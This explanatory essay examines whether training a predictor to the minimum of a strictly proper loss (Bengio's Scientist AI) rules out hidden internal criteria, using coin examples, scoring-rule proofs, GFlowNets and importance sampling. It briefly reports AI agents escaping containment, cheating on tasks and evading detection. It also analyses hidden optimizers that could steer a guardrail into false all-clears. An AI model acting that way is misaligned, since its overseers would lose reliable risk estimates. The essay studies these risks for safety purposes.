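# Does minimizing a proper scoring loss make a network's internal criteria match the true posterior?

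## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Its chief proponent is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, laid out the plan in February 2025 without any equations. The mathematics came from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper dated July 14, 2026. Ten of the sixteen authors of the later paper belong to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

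The design centers on a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from a target. Bengio wants a loss with a single lowest point that only the exact answers of Bayesian probability theory can reach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the objective as "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor". The argument is that a network trained close to that point has no freedom to favor one outcome over another, and so can't have a hidden aim. If that is right, a fact about the loss could replace inspecting the network's internals. Judging the argument requires some ideas from probability, which a coin can illustrate.

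### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Suppose a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and nobody knows which. A *prior* gives the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data; here each of the three gets 1/3. Three tosses then land heads, heads, tails. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. For a bias of 0.2, the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032.

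Bayes' rule combines the two. It multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis h, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The probabilities on the left are the *posterior*.

| Bias | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.032 | 0.0107 | 0.112 |
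| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.0417 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.128 | 0.0427 | 0.449 |

(The order of the tosses makes no difference. Counting all three possible orders would triple every likelihood, and the factor cancels in the division.)

A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This *posterior prediction* gives heads a probability of 0.112 × 0.2 + 0.439 × 0.5 + 0.449 × 0.8, or about 0.601. Using only the most probable hypothesis would give 0.8, a much more confident answer, even though that hypothesis is only one percentage point more probable than the next. Bengio and colleagues consider this averaging a main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, they want a system to report the averaged risk rather than arbitrarily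 settle on the reassuring explanation.

The *true posterior* is the exact posterior for a stated prior and a stated dataset. It may not describe the coin correctly. If the coin's real bias is 0.35, all three hypotheses are wrong, and the true posterior is still 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449. Bengio and his co-authors accept this. They call a system honest when its answers follow from the prior and the data and are not influenced by the effects those answers will have, so an honest system can still be mistaken.

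### Why a network has to approximate

With three hypotheses, the calculation takes one line of arithmetic. But Scientist AI is meant to handle statements in ordinary language, where the sums grow very quickly. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet if it has rained is easy to state, but to find the probability that it has rained if the grass is wet, one has to add up all the other ways grass gets wet, including snow, sleet and sprinklers, along with every relevant fact the question leaves out.

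Bengio and co-authors' remedy is *amortized inference*, which trains a network once, at length, so that it can then return approximate posterior answers quickly instead of doing a fresh calculation for each query. An amortized network for the coin would take in the counts of heads and tails and output the chance of heads, without going through the hypotheses one at a time in any way an observer could follow. One tool they have in mind is the GFlowNet, a network trained to build objects step by step so that it produces each one with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would draw each hypothesis with its posterior probability. As of 2025, researchers had tried such methods only on specialized theories short enough for small networks to write down.

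### The proposal in outline

The 2025 plan has a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions. The main parts of the 2026 version are a Predictor and an Explainer.

The *Predictor* takes a query, "how probable is y, given x?", and returns a number between 0 and 1. If its dataset contains the three tosses and y is "the fourth toss lands heads", it should return 0.601. It keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues define it purely as a function from queries to probabilities, so two networks that return the same numbers count as the same Predictor even if their internals differ.

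The *Explainer* generates latent statements, which are statements about unobserved things that help explain the data. For the coin, it might generate "the bias is 0.8". The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. Bengio and his co-authors use the Explainer to save computation, not to determine what is true, but it still affects which statements the Predictor evaluates. It acts as a *proposal*, a distribution used to select hypotheses for evaluation before they are weighted by their plausibility.

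The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run and distinguishes claims from facts. A web page that calls the Earth flat is recorded as someone's claim. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a latent statement, which the Explainer must propose whenever the system tries to explain the record. Only a few entries, such as direct measurements and proved theorems, are recorded as fact. The preferred prior shrinks exponentially with the length of a hypothesis, so ten extra bits of description lower a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This is expected to count against theories of the world that contain hidden schemers. However, the penalty applies to hypotheses, and a criterion inside the network is not one of the hypotheses the prior covers.

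Finally, training must not reward, penalize or select a Predictor based on the effects of its answers. This rule covers the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. The reason, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, is that a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts could gain by making the world easier to forecast, or by misleading people into giving it more computing power. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its answers, but only a separate *guardrail* acts on those forecasts. The guardrail is ordinary code that uses the Predictor to estimate how much a given output would raise the odds of harm, and withholds the output if the estimate is too high.

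Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting claims from facts must achieve but give no finished algorithm for doing it. They also specify their loss only by listing properties that a formula would have to satisfy.

### What an internal criterion is

A network that cannot examine every hypothesis must rank or filter them. An *internal criterion* is any quantity computed inside the network that determines which hypotheses the network considers or keeps, or how it ranks them. This quantity may or may not match the posterior.

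If a network has room for only two of the three coins and keeps the two with the highest posterior, it drops the coin of bias 0.2, rescales the posteriors of the others to 0.494 and 0.506, and returns 0.652 as the probability of heads. That is about 0.05 too high, even though the network chose the coins by their true posterior. If it ranks the coins by something else and drops the one of bias 0.8, it returns 0.439, which wrongly makes heads less likely than tails. A network with time for all three coins can return the correct 0.601 whatever rule it uses to order them. So a criterion that departs from the posterior can make the answers wrong or have no effect on them, and wrong answers do not prove that the criterion departed from the posterior.

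Many departures from the true posterior would be innocent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are an excellent theory of large molecules, but working out what they imply takes more computation than any network has. A network with a limited budget will therefore underrate how well those equations fit the data and favor the rougher rules of chemistry, which take less computation to apply. Its choice of theory then depends on computation as well as on prior and likelihood. They also compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Which mountains the searcher finds depends on where it looks, and it can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

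Other departures from the posterior would be dangerous. Suppose tails stands for harm, and a guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds 0.37. Under the exact posterior, that probability is 0.399, so the guardrail blocks the action. A network that has dropped the coin of bias 0.2 estimates it at 0.348, so the action goes through. The network may have dropped the coin because it lacked capacity, or because it has a criterion that rejects explanations on which harm is likely. A single answer can't distinguish these causes, but over many answers their effects differ greatly. Errors from limited capacity should fall in various directions, and a cautious threshold can compensate for many of them, whereas a criterion biased against explanations that predict harm underestimates the risk whenever the guardrail is needed. Bengio and colleagues worry about this second pattern, in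 which the network gives a long run of false all-clears that are consistent with one another.

The background to this worry is a set of incidents that Bengio recalls in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). In the preceding months, AI agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to escape detection and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. The Predictor has a different design and is not supposed to be an agent. The proposal is meant to give a reason, in advance, why no such goal could operate inside it.

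### The argument and the replies

In its boldest form the reason runs as follows.

1. **The minimum is the posterior.** The loss is zero when every answer matches the true posterior and above zero otherwise. The familiar way to get such a loss is a *strictly proper scoring loss*, one whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the right one and only then; short proofs establish this for the losses in common use.
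2. **Training approaches the minimum.** More computation brings the answers closer to the posterior. The 2025 plan has the system generate its own practice examples from its theories, so that computing power, and not the supply of data, sets the limit.
3. **Therefore nothing inside the network pursues another criterion.** At the minimum only one answer to each query is possible, and a hidden aim would have nothing to choose between.

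Bengio and his co-authors assert the premises about the minimum and about training, the second on the condition that there is enough computation. The conclusion, as worded here, is stronger than anything in either paper. Bengio and colleagues came near it in 2025, when they argued that a unique correct answer to each query removes the freedom a hidden process would need to manipulate outcomes, but that claim is about outputs. In 2026 they allowed that a Predictor's hidden layers might contain deductions that never appear in its answers. They also listed as a remaining concern an optimizer in the weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio also granted that some beliefs could stay hidden in the network, but maintained that questions asked in natural language would get honest answers. The step from "only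 one answer is possible" to "the network uses only one criterion" therefore needs the most scrutiny.

Critics reply with three objections. First, the loss depends only on the network's answers, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that reach the same answers by different internal criteria. Second, no finite network reaches the minimum loss, and a different criterion can change the answers when the loss is above the minimum. Third, if the loss gives a query no weight, the network can give any answer to it without raising the loss.

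The central theorem of the proponents' 2026 safety case relies on the claims that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, whatever their internal workings, and that training does not greatly favor them. The safety case therefore does not depend on the bold conclusion. For readers who doubt the claim about training, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler fallback argument that a Predictor trained long enough comes to share the safety they assume the posterior has.

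## Why only the posterior reaches the lowest loss

The premise that the posterior minimizes the loss depends on a short mathematical result about scoring probabilities, and on training examples chosen so that the probability to be predicted is the posterior. The mathematical result is sound, but the choice of examples needs more care, because quite different answers can minimize the same loss depending on where the examples come from.

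### Log loss

Take a single yes-or-no query, and let p be the probability that the answer is yes. A predictor returns the number q. *Log loss* charges it −ln q if the answer turns out to be yes and −ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be no, where ln is the natural logarithm. Confidence in the right answer costs almost nothing, while confidence in the wrong one is expensive: returning 0.99 when the answer is no costs 4.6, against 0.69 for returning 0.5. Since yes comes up with probability p, the expected loss is

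L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Adding and then subtracting the value of this expression at q = p splits it in two:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

H(p) is the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It does not contain q, so no predictor can lower it. A predictor can change only the other term, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the *excess loss*, the amount by which a predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value.

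It remains to show that KL is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For every positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1, and the two are equal only at u = 1. Putting q ÷ p and then (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p) in the place of u gives

−KL(p ‖ q) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0

with equality only if q = p. So expected log loss has a single lowest point, and it lies at the right probability. A query with more than two possible answers adds terms to the sums and changes nothing else in the proof.

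### The Brier score and its relatives

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between q and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Its expected value also splits into a part that no predictor can change and a part that vanishes only at p:

B(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For the fourth toss of the coin, where p = 0.601, predicting p gives the lowest possible expected log loss, 0.673, and the lowest possible expected Brier score, 0.240. Any other prediction gives a higher expected value of both.

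| Probability of heads returned | How a predictor could arrive at it | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.601 | averages all three coins | 0 | 0 |
| 0.652 | drops the coin of bias 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | always answers one half | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.439 | drops the coin of bias 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | uses only the most probable coin | 0.104 | 0.040 |

The two scores rank the answers in the same order here, although they penalize errors differently. Dropping the coin with bias 0.2 raises the log loss less than 1 percent above its unavoidable minimum, yet this omission let the harmful action past the guardrail in the earlier example.

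Leonard Savage described in 1971 what such scores have in common, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended his account in 2007 to very general kinds of probability distribution. The lowest achievable expected loss, plotted against p, is the curve H(p) for log loss and p(1 − p) for the Brier score. Both curves are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peak at one half. If a predictor returns q, its expected loss as a function of p is the straight line that touches the curve at q. Because the curve bends downward everywhere, it lies below that line except at the point of contact, so the predictor achieves the lowest expected loss only if q = p. Any curve that bends downward everywhere yields a strictly proper loss in this way, so there are infinitely many such losses.

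Many reasonable-looking losses are not lowest at the true probability. If the loss is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, instead of the squared difference, the expected loss on the coin is 0.480 for returning 0.601 and 0.399 for returning 1. A predictor trained on that loss would learn to be certain of heads. Reweighting outcomes can also move the minimum. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues remarked that a classifier trained with log loss has no goal, whereas one whose training puts twice the weight on one class has a preference. The coin example supports their remark, since counting every heads toss twice moves the minimum from 0.601 to 0.751. Doubling the weight of an entire query, heads and tails alike, leaves the minimum where it was. A weighted sum of strictly proper losses over many queries is therefore lowest only if every query with positive weight gets its correct probability.

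### Which probability the loss scores

These proofs hold for any probability p of the outcome, so they don't show that p is a posterior. Suppose a coin's real bias is 0.35 and a predictor is trained with log loss on an endless run of its tosses. The loss is lowest at 0.35. If the predictor is trained only on the three recorded tosses, repeated, the loss is lowest at two thirds, because two of the three were heads. If it is trained on sentences in which people guess the fourth toss, and 70 percent of them guess heads, the loss is lowest at 0.7. The loss is strictly proper in all three cases, but none of them gives 0.601.

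The guessing example is a small version of how companies first train a language model. Next-word training scores the network on the word somebody wrote, so at the minimum the network reproduces how often each continuation occurs in text. This can also be called a posterior, but it is about what a document will say next, and the probability that people write a statement can be far from the probability that it is true. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that their target contains the ordinary next-word target. For any opening words, one can form the statement that the text continues with a given word, and the posterior probabilities of all such statements give the usual next-word predictions. Word frequencies alone, however, do not determine whether a claim is true.

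Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that standard objectives also let a learner rely entirely on one of several equally good explanations. For the coin, relying only on the most likely bias gives 0.8 instead of the average.

Making the posterior the target therefore requires either outcomes that occur with posterior probability or a loss that can be computed without outcomes, and both are available.

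### Training on simulated worlds

A computer that can simulate the prior can produce outcomes with the right probabilities. For example, it can pick one of the three coins at random, toss it three times, and record the coin and the tosses. In 30,000 runs, each coin comes up about 10,000 times. The sequence heads, heads, tails appears in about 320 runs with the coin of bias 0.2, 1,250 with the fair coin and 1,280 with the coin of bias 0.8. Those are 11.2, 43.9 and 44.9 percent of the 2,850 runs that show the sequence. These percentages are the posterior probabilities of the three coins, obtained without applying Bayes' rule. A fourth toss in each of the 2,850 runs would land heads about 1,713 times, or 60.1 percent.

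A network q can now learn to name the coin from the tosses. Its loss is log loss averaged over simulated pairs of a hypothesis h and a dataset D:

L = E[ −ln q(h | D) ], with h drawn from P(h) and D drawn from P(D | h)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(h) × P(D | h) equals P(D) × P(h | D). Each simulated hypothesis is thus also one draw from the posterior for the dataset that came with it, and the split into entropy and divergence applies to every dataset separately:

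L = E[ H(P(h | D)) + KL(P(h | D) ‖ q(h | D)) ], averaged over D

The loss is lowest only if q returns the exact posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce. In *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, Papamakarios and Murray (2016) proposed training on pairs of parameters and simulated datasets, a method now called *neural posterior estimation*. It helps when scientists can run a model forward but can't write down its likelihood. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) applies the same identity to epidemics. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) says that learning a posterior without samples from it "may seem surprising", and gives the explanation used above, that one sample per simulated dataset is enough.

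Müller and others dispense with naming the hypothesis. In a *prior-data fitted network*, the subject of Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, the training program simulates a whole dataset, hides one outcome y, and scores the network on predicting y from the rest of the data D and the accompanying input x:

L = E[ −ln q(y | x, D) ]

This loss equals the expected divergence of the network's prediction from the posterior prediction, plus a constant. So if some setting of the weights can represent the posterior prediction, a network at the minimum loss outputs that prediction wherever it is defined. In the coin example, such a network would learn to return 0.601 after heads, heads, tails, even though the training signal would never include the three biases. The loss does not require the network to compute a posterior over coins as an intermediate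 step.

Müller and colleagues tested their networks on small problems with Gaussian processes, a family of models for unknown smooth curves whose exact posterior can be computed. The networks' averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with the number of simulated datasets. On a harder variant that has no exact formula, their network came closer to the target than the two standard methods they compared it with, and ran more than 200 times as fast. They could compare the methods without the exact answer because the unknown constant in the loss is the same for each.

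*Likelihood-free inference of phylogenetic tree posterior distributions* (2025), which applies the method to evolutionary trees, states that the guarantee holds only if the family of functions is rich enough to contain the posterior and the optimizer finds the best member. The simulator must also draw hypotheses from the prior. Papamakarios and Murray proved that if it draws them from another distribution, the network learns the posterior multiplied by the ratio of that distribution to the prior. For example, if the program picks the fair coin half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the loss is lowest for a network that returns 0.570 for the fourth toss. Dividing the learned probabilities by the ratio and rescaling them restores 0.601, but this requires knowing the ratio.

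Drawing simulations from a distribution other than the prior can reduce the number needed. On a toy problem with one unknown number, Papamakarios and Murray needed 10,000 simulations from the prior to learn the posterior for a wide range of observations. When they concentrated the simulations on hypotheses that looked plausible after an earlier round, 1,800 were enough, but the network was then accurate only near the observed value.

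This matters for Scientist AI because the 2025 plan would train the inference machine largely on examples generated by the world model, which is itself a trained network. Suppose the world model omits the coin of bias 0.2 and generates tosses from the other two in proportion to their posteriors. An inference machine with no excess loss on those examples returns 0.652, because it matches the world model exactly, including its mistake.

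### Trajectory balance

The alternative is a loss that compares the network's probabilities with a score that a program can calculate. GFlowNets, which build objects step by step, are trained with this kind of loss. A GFlowNet building a hypothesis about the coin first chooses between "fair" and "biased". If it chooses "biased", it then chooses between "toward heads" (a bias of 0.8) and "toward tails" (0.2). The score R of each finished hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, which is 0.0417 for the fair coin, 0.0427 for the coin biased toward heads and 0.0107 for the coin biased toward tails.

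Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, a paper whose authors include Emmanuel Bengio as well as Yoshua Bengio, gave the loss now in wide use. For a sequence of steps τ that leads from the empty start s₀ through the partial objects s₁, s₂ and so on to a finished object x, it is

L(τ) = ( ln [ Z × ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) ÷ ( R(x) × ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ) ] )²

The sign ∏ denotes a product over the steps of the sequence. P_F is the network's probability for each forward step. P_B assigns a probability to each way a partial object could have been reached, and equals 1 when there is only one way, as with the coin. Z is a single adjustable number.

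Suppose the loss is zero for every complete sequence. In the coin example this means that Z × P_F(h) = R(h) for each hypothesis h, where P_F(h) is the probability of building h. The probabilities P_F(h) add up to 1, so adding the three equations gives Z = 0.095, the sum of the scores and hence the total probability of the data. Dividing by Z yields

P_F(h) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ P(D)

which is Bayes' rule. The network must choose "fair" with probability 0.439 and, after "biased", choose "toward heads" with probability 0.8, which makes 0.449 for that coin overall. A network that built each coin one time in three would have, at the same Z, losses of 0.075 for the fair coin, 0.089 for the heads-biased one and 1.18 for the tails-biased one, and no other value of Z would bring all three to zero. Whitammer and colleagues prove the general case in both directions: a network that builds objects in proportion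 to their scores can reach zero loss on every sequence, and zero loss on every sequence guarantees such a network. (Where several sequences of steps lead to the same object, more than one set of step probabilities can do it.)

This method aims to build candidates in proportion to their scores, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest score. A reward-maximizing builder would produce the heads-biased coin every time, even though its score is only slightly higher (0.0427 against 0.0417).

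Trajectory balance is a consistency condition between the network's probabilities and the score, not a scoring rule in the strict sense. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with an outcome, and its minimum is generally above zero because outcomes remain uncertain even when the probability is right. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) distinguishes the balance equation, which by itself gives nothing to train on, from the loss made by squaring the mismatch, which is never negative and is zero exactly when the equation holds. A trajectory-balance loss of zero is therefore recognizable as the minimum, whereas nobody can tell how much of a network's log loss is excess without knowing the entropy of the true posterior. But trajectory balance requires the value of prior times likelihood for each hypothesis, while simulation requires only a program that can draw from the prior and generate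 data. The two approaches are still related, since Whitammer and colleagues show that training on sequences the network generates amounts to minimizing a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The theorem requires the condition to hold for every sequence, but no program can check all sequences when their number grows exponentially with their length. Training therefore uses a sample, usually drawn from the network's own current policy or a more random version of it. As *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) notes, the guarantee holds only if the sampling covers all valid sequences. If the coin-builder never tries "toward tails", it can set Z to 0.0843, give that coin no probability, and reach zero loss on everything it does try. Its prediction for the fourth toss is then 0.652 again. Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so with endless training they would eventually try the neglected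 coin, but this may take a long time. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a GFlowNet with a standard exploration rule that keeps sampling from a region it has already fitted well and misrepresents other regions of high probability.

Zero loss gives the true posterior only if the scores are also correct. Scientist AI would often have to estimate the likelihood with its own inference machine, because exact likelihoods can't be computed except for small theories. If that estimate is half the correct value for the tails-biased coin and the GFlowNet fits the resulting scores perfectly, the loss is zero, but the prediction is 0.625 because the network has learned the posterior for the wrong likelihood.

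### What the proponents assert

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that when the loss for a GFlowNet or related method reaches its minimum of zero, the network gives exactly the desired conditional probability. They added that this solution is unique except where the conditional probability is undefined. They cited the posterior over theories as an example, since it is the only distribution proportional to prior times likelihood.

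Their safety argument depends on this uniqueness, because "multiple equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes". They were worried about queries whose condition has probability zero, where Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and every answer satisfies the objective. To avoid this, they exclude inconsistent questions.

They also discussed forecasts that make themselves true, which can give a question several correct answers. Suppose that publishing a 90 percent chance of a bank's failure would start a run and make failure 90 percent likely, while publishing 5 percent would keep depositors calm and make it 5 percent likely. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system trained only for accuracy could give either. The 2026 paper handles this by treating publication as an intervention. The Predictor estimates the probability of failure if the published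 figure is 90 percent and, separately, if it is 5 percent. Each of these queries has one right answer. The surrounding code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, then picks which figure to publish by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Moving the choice from the network into the code improves oversight, though someone still has to make that choice well.

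The uniqueness claim itself changes status between the papers. What the earlier one asserted of existing methods, the later one imposes as a requirement on an objective J. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, Pₙ is the true posterior given a dataset of n records, and Q is a Predictor. J must never be negative, and must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

Equivalently, J(Q) is zero only if Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every query in a fixed family. They add that any sequence of Predictors whose loss falls toward the minimum must approach the posterior on each query. This covers the case where the posterior is exactly 0 or 1, which the trained network can approach but never return.

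They do not construct J, but it is easy to write down a formula that meets the requirement. Give each query in the family a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and set

J(Q) = ∑ w × (Q(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x))²

This is the excess Brier score. It is zero at the posterior and positive elsewhere, so reducing it to zero makes every answer match its target. It can't be used for training, because computing it requires the posterior that the network is supposed to supply. A suitable J therefore exists, but the open problem is to find one that a computer can evaluate for statements in ordinary language. That would require either a simulator for whole worlds described in such statements or a usable value of prior times likelihood for each theory of those worlds. Simulation-based training and trajectory balance solve this problem for coins, curves and epidemics.

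### Safety in the limit

Given such a J and enough computation, safety follows under one further assumption. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight, and define the residual risk a(Q) of a Predictor Q. This is the amount by which deploying Q behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers at all. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A decrease counts as zero.) The designers set a ceiling, A_safe. As the training time t grows, the argument runs, the Predictor Qₜ approaches the posterior on the queries of interest, so its guarded version approaches the posterior's guarded version, and therefore

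a(Qₜ) → a(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe

The inequality on the right is the assumption that the exact posterior, deployed behind the guardrail, would be safe over the whole course of its use. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, which does not ensure this, as the paper acknowledges, because many acceptable risks can add up. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases simply add, the odds grow by a factor of about 148. The convergence on the left is also an assumption, and a weaker one than it may look. It requires the share of deployment queries with a noticeable error to shrink toward zero, so some answers can still be bad at any finite stage.

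One step of the short derivation needs a condition that it leaves out. The guardrail withholds an answer when the estimated added risk reaches a threshold, so a small change in the estimate can change the decision. Suppose the posterior's estimate is exactly at the threshold, so the answer is withheld. A sequence of Predictors whose estimates approach the posterior's from below will release the answer every time, however close they get. The derivation therefore needs either the posterior's estimates to stay some distance from the threshold or the cases where the decisions differ not to matter for H. This gap looks repairable, because a safety margin, which the paper recommends elsewhere for handling approximation errors, would deal with most of the problem.

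The result is attractive because it holds whether or not Qₜ reasons like a Bayesian, contains an optimizer or uses its own criterion to choose hypotheses. If Qₜ's answers converge to the posterior's, its guarded behavior has whatever safety the posterior has. But because the result doesn't depend on how the network works internally, it can't show that nothing inside the network follows another criterion.

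### What the minimum fixes

The theorem that only the posterior reaches the lowest loss holds for strictly proper losses on properly simulated data, and for trajectory balance with correct scores and full coverage. It is a theorem about functions, because J takes a Predictor as input and a Predictor consists only of its answers. The network's weights, layers and intermediate quantities therefore affect J only if they change an answer.

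The minimum that the theorem identifies also depends on the prior and the dataset. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described the training target as the posterior under a "fairly uninformed flat prior", while both papers favor a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a hypothesis. For the coin, the flat prior leads to a prediction of 0.601 for heads. If describing the fair coin takes one bit and describing each of the others takes two, a length-based prior gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the true posterior prediction is 0.570. Each prediction is the unique minimum of its own loss, so a network that reaches either one has zero excess loss. If tails again stands for harm and the guardrail blocks anything riskier than 0.41, it allows the action when the network was trained with the flat prior, which puts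 the risk at 0.399, but blocks it when the network was trained with the length-based prior, which puts the risk at 0.430.

The limit result is relative in the same way, because the residual risk a(Q) is a probability under Pₙ and not a frequency in the world. If the dataset contains no trace of some hazard, the posterior gives that hazard too little probability, and the error carries over to both the guardrail built on the posterior and the calculation that certifies the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. In exchange, the gap between training and deployment becomes an optimization problem. The target and the measure of harm come from the same posterior, so more computation can bring the network closer to both without more data.

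## How different internal criteria can give the same answers

Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor by its answers alone. It assigns each query on a fixed list a number strictly between 0 and 1, to a fixed number of binary digits, and that number may depend only on the query. Every J that meets the paper's requirement must therefore have the same value for any two networks that give the same answers, at every level of loss.

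After heads, heads, tails, one network might average the three coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posteriors, to get 0.601. Another might divide the probability of heads, heads, tails, heads (0.0571) by the probability of the first three tosses (0.095). A third might look up the answer in a table stored in its weights during training, with one entry for each count of heads and tails. If the three networks also agree on all other queries, they are the same Predictor, but only the first computes a posterior for each coin, and the third contains no hypotheses.

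### A proposal that ranks the coins backwards

None of these networks uses a wrong criterion, but a network can use one and still give the right answer. *Importance sampling*, a standard statistical method, shows how. When statisticians can't easily draw from the distribution they want, they draw from a more convenient one, the proposal, and weight each draw to correct for the difference.

Suppose a network samples the coins with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the reverse of their posterior order. It then weights each draw by the coin's likelihood divided by its proposal probability. (The prior is the same for all three coins, so it cancels.)

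| Bias | Proposal | Weight per draw | Draws in 1,000 | Total weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.053 | 600 | 32 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.417 | 300 | 125 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 100 | 128 | 0.449 |

The last column is the exact posterior. The network returns 0.601 for the chance of heads with the weights, and would return 0.35 without them.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If r is a coin's proposal probability and L its likelihood, in the long run the coin makes up a share r of the draws and has a weight of L ÷ r each time. Its total weight is therefore proportional to r × (L ÷ r), which is L. The proposal cancels out as long as it gives every coin a nonzero probability.

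If tails again stands for harm, this network mostly samples the coin that makes harm most likely. Exchanging the first and last proposal probabilities gives a network that mostly samples the coin that makes harm least likely. Its weights are 0.32, 0.417 and 0.213, and it also returns 0.601. The two networks therefore have the same loss, even though one search is biased toward alarm and the other toward reassurance. This holds only with unlimited sampling, because the proposal affects the answer when there are few draws.

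Both networks still contain the posterior, as the product of proposal and weight. Any network that answers every query correctly must contain enough information to reconstruct the posterior, because an observer could work it out from the answers. But the network may not use the posterior to decide which hypotheses to examine, and the bold conclusion, that nothing inside the network follows another criterion, requires that it does.

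### Two routes to one theory

Importance sampling can draw samples using an unusual criterion and still give the same answers, because it corrects for that criterion afterwards. GFlowNets, networks that build objects step by step, can also reach the same answers using different internal criteria, but they need no correction.

Let x be a theory that combines two assumptions, a and b, which the network can write down in either order. Let y be a theory that contains b but not a, so the network can reach it only through b. Both have a score of 1, so a correct network builds each half the time. For any number β between 0 and 1, we can set the network to write a first with probability β/2, and b first otherwise. From a it can only go on to x. From b it goes on to y with probability 1/(2 − β), and otherwise to x.

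Trajectory balance, the loss described earlier, is zero if two products agree for every building sequence. One is Z times the network's step probabilities, where Z is the sum of the scores, here 2. The other is the score times the backward probabilities P_B, which say how likely each route is, given the finished object. If x came through a with probability β, the products are:

| Sequence | Z × forward probabilities | Score × backward probabilities |
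|---|---|---|
| a, then x | 2 × β/2 = β | β |
| b, then x | 2 × (1 − β/2) × (1 − β)/(2 − β) = 1 − β | 1 − β |
| b, then y | 2 × (1 − β/2) × 1/(2 − β) = 1 | 1 |

The loss is zero for every β, and the output is the same 50/50 split each time. What changes is how the network gets there:

| β | Starts with a | From b, goes on to y | Builds x | Builds y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
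| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

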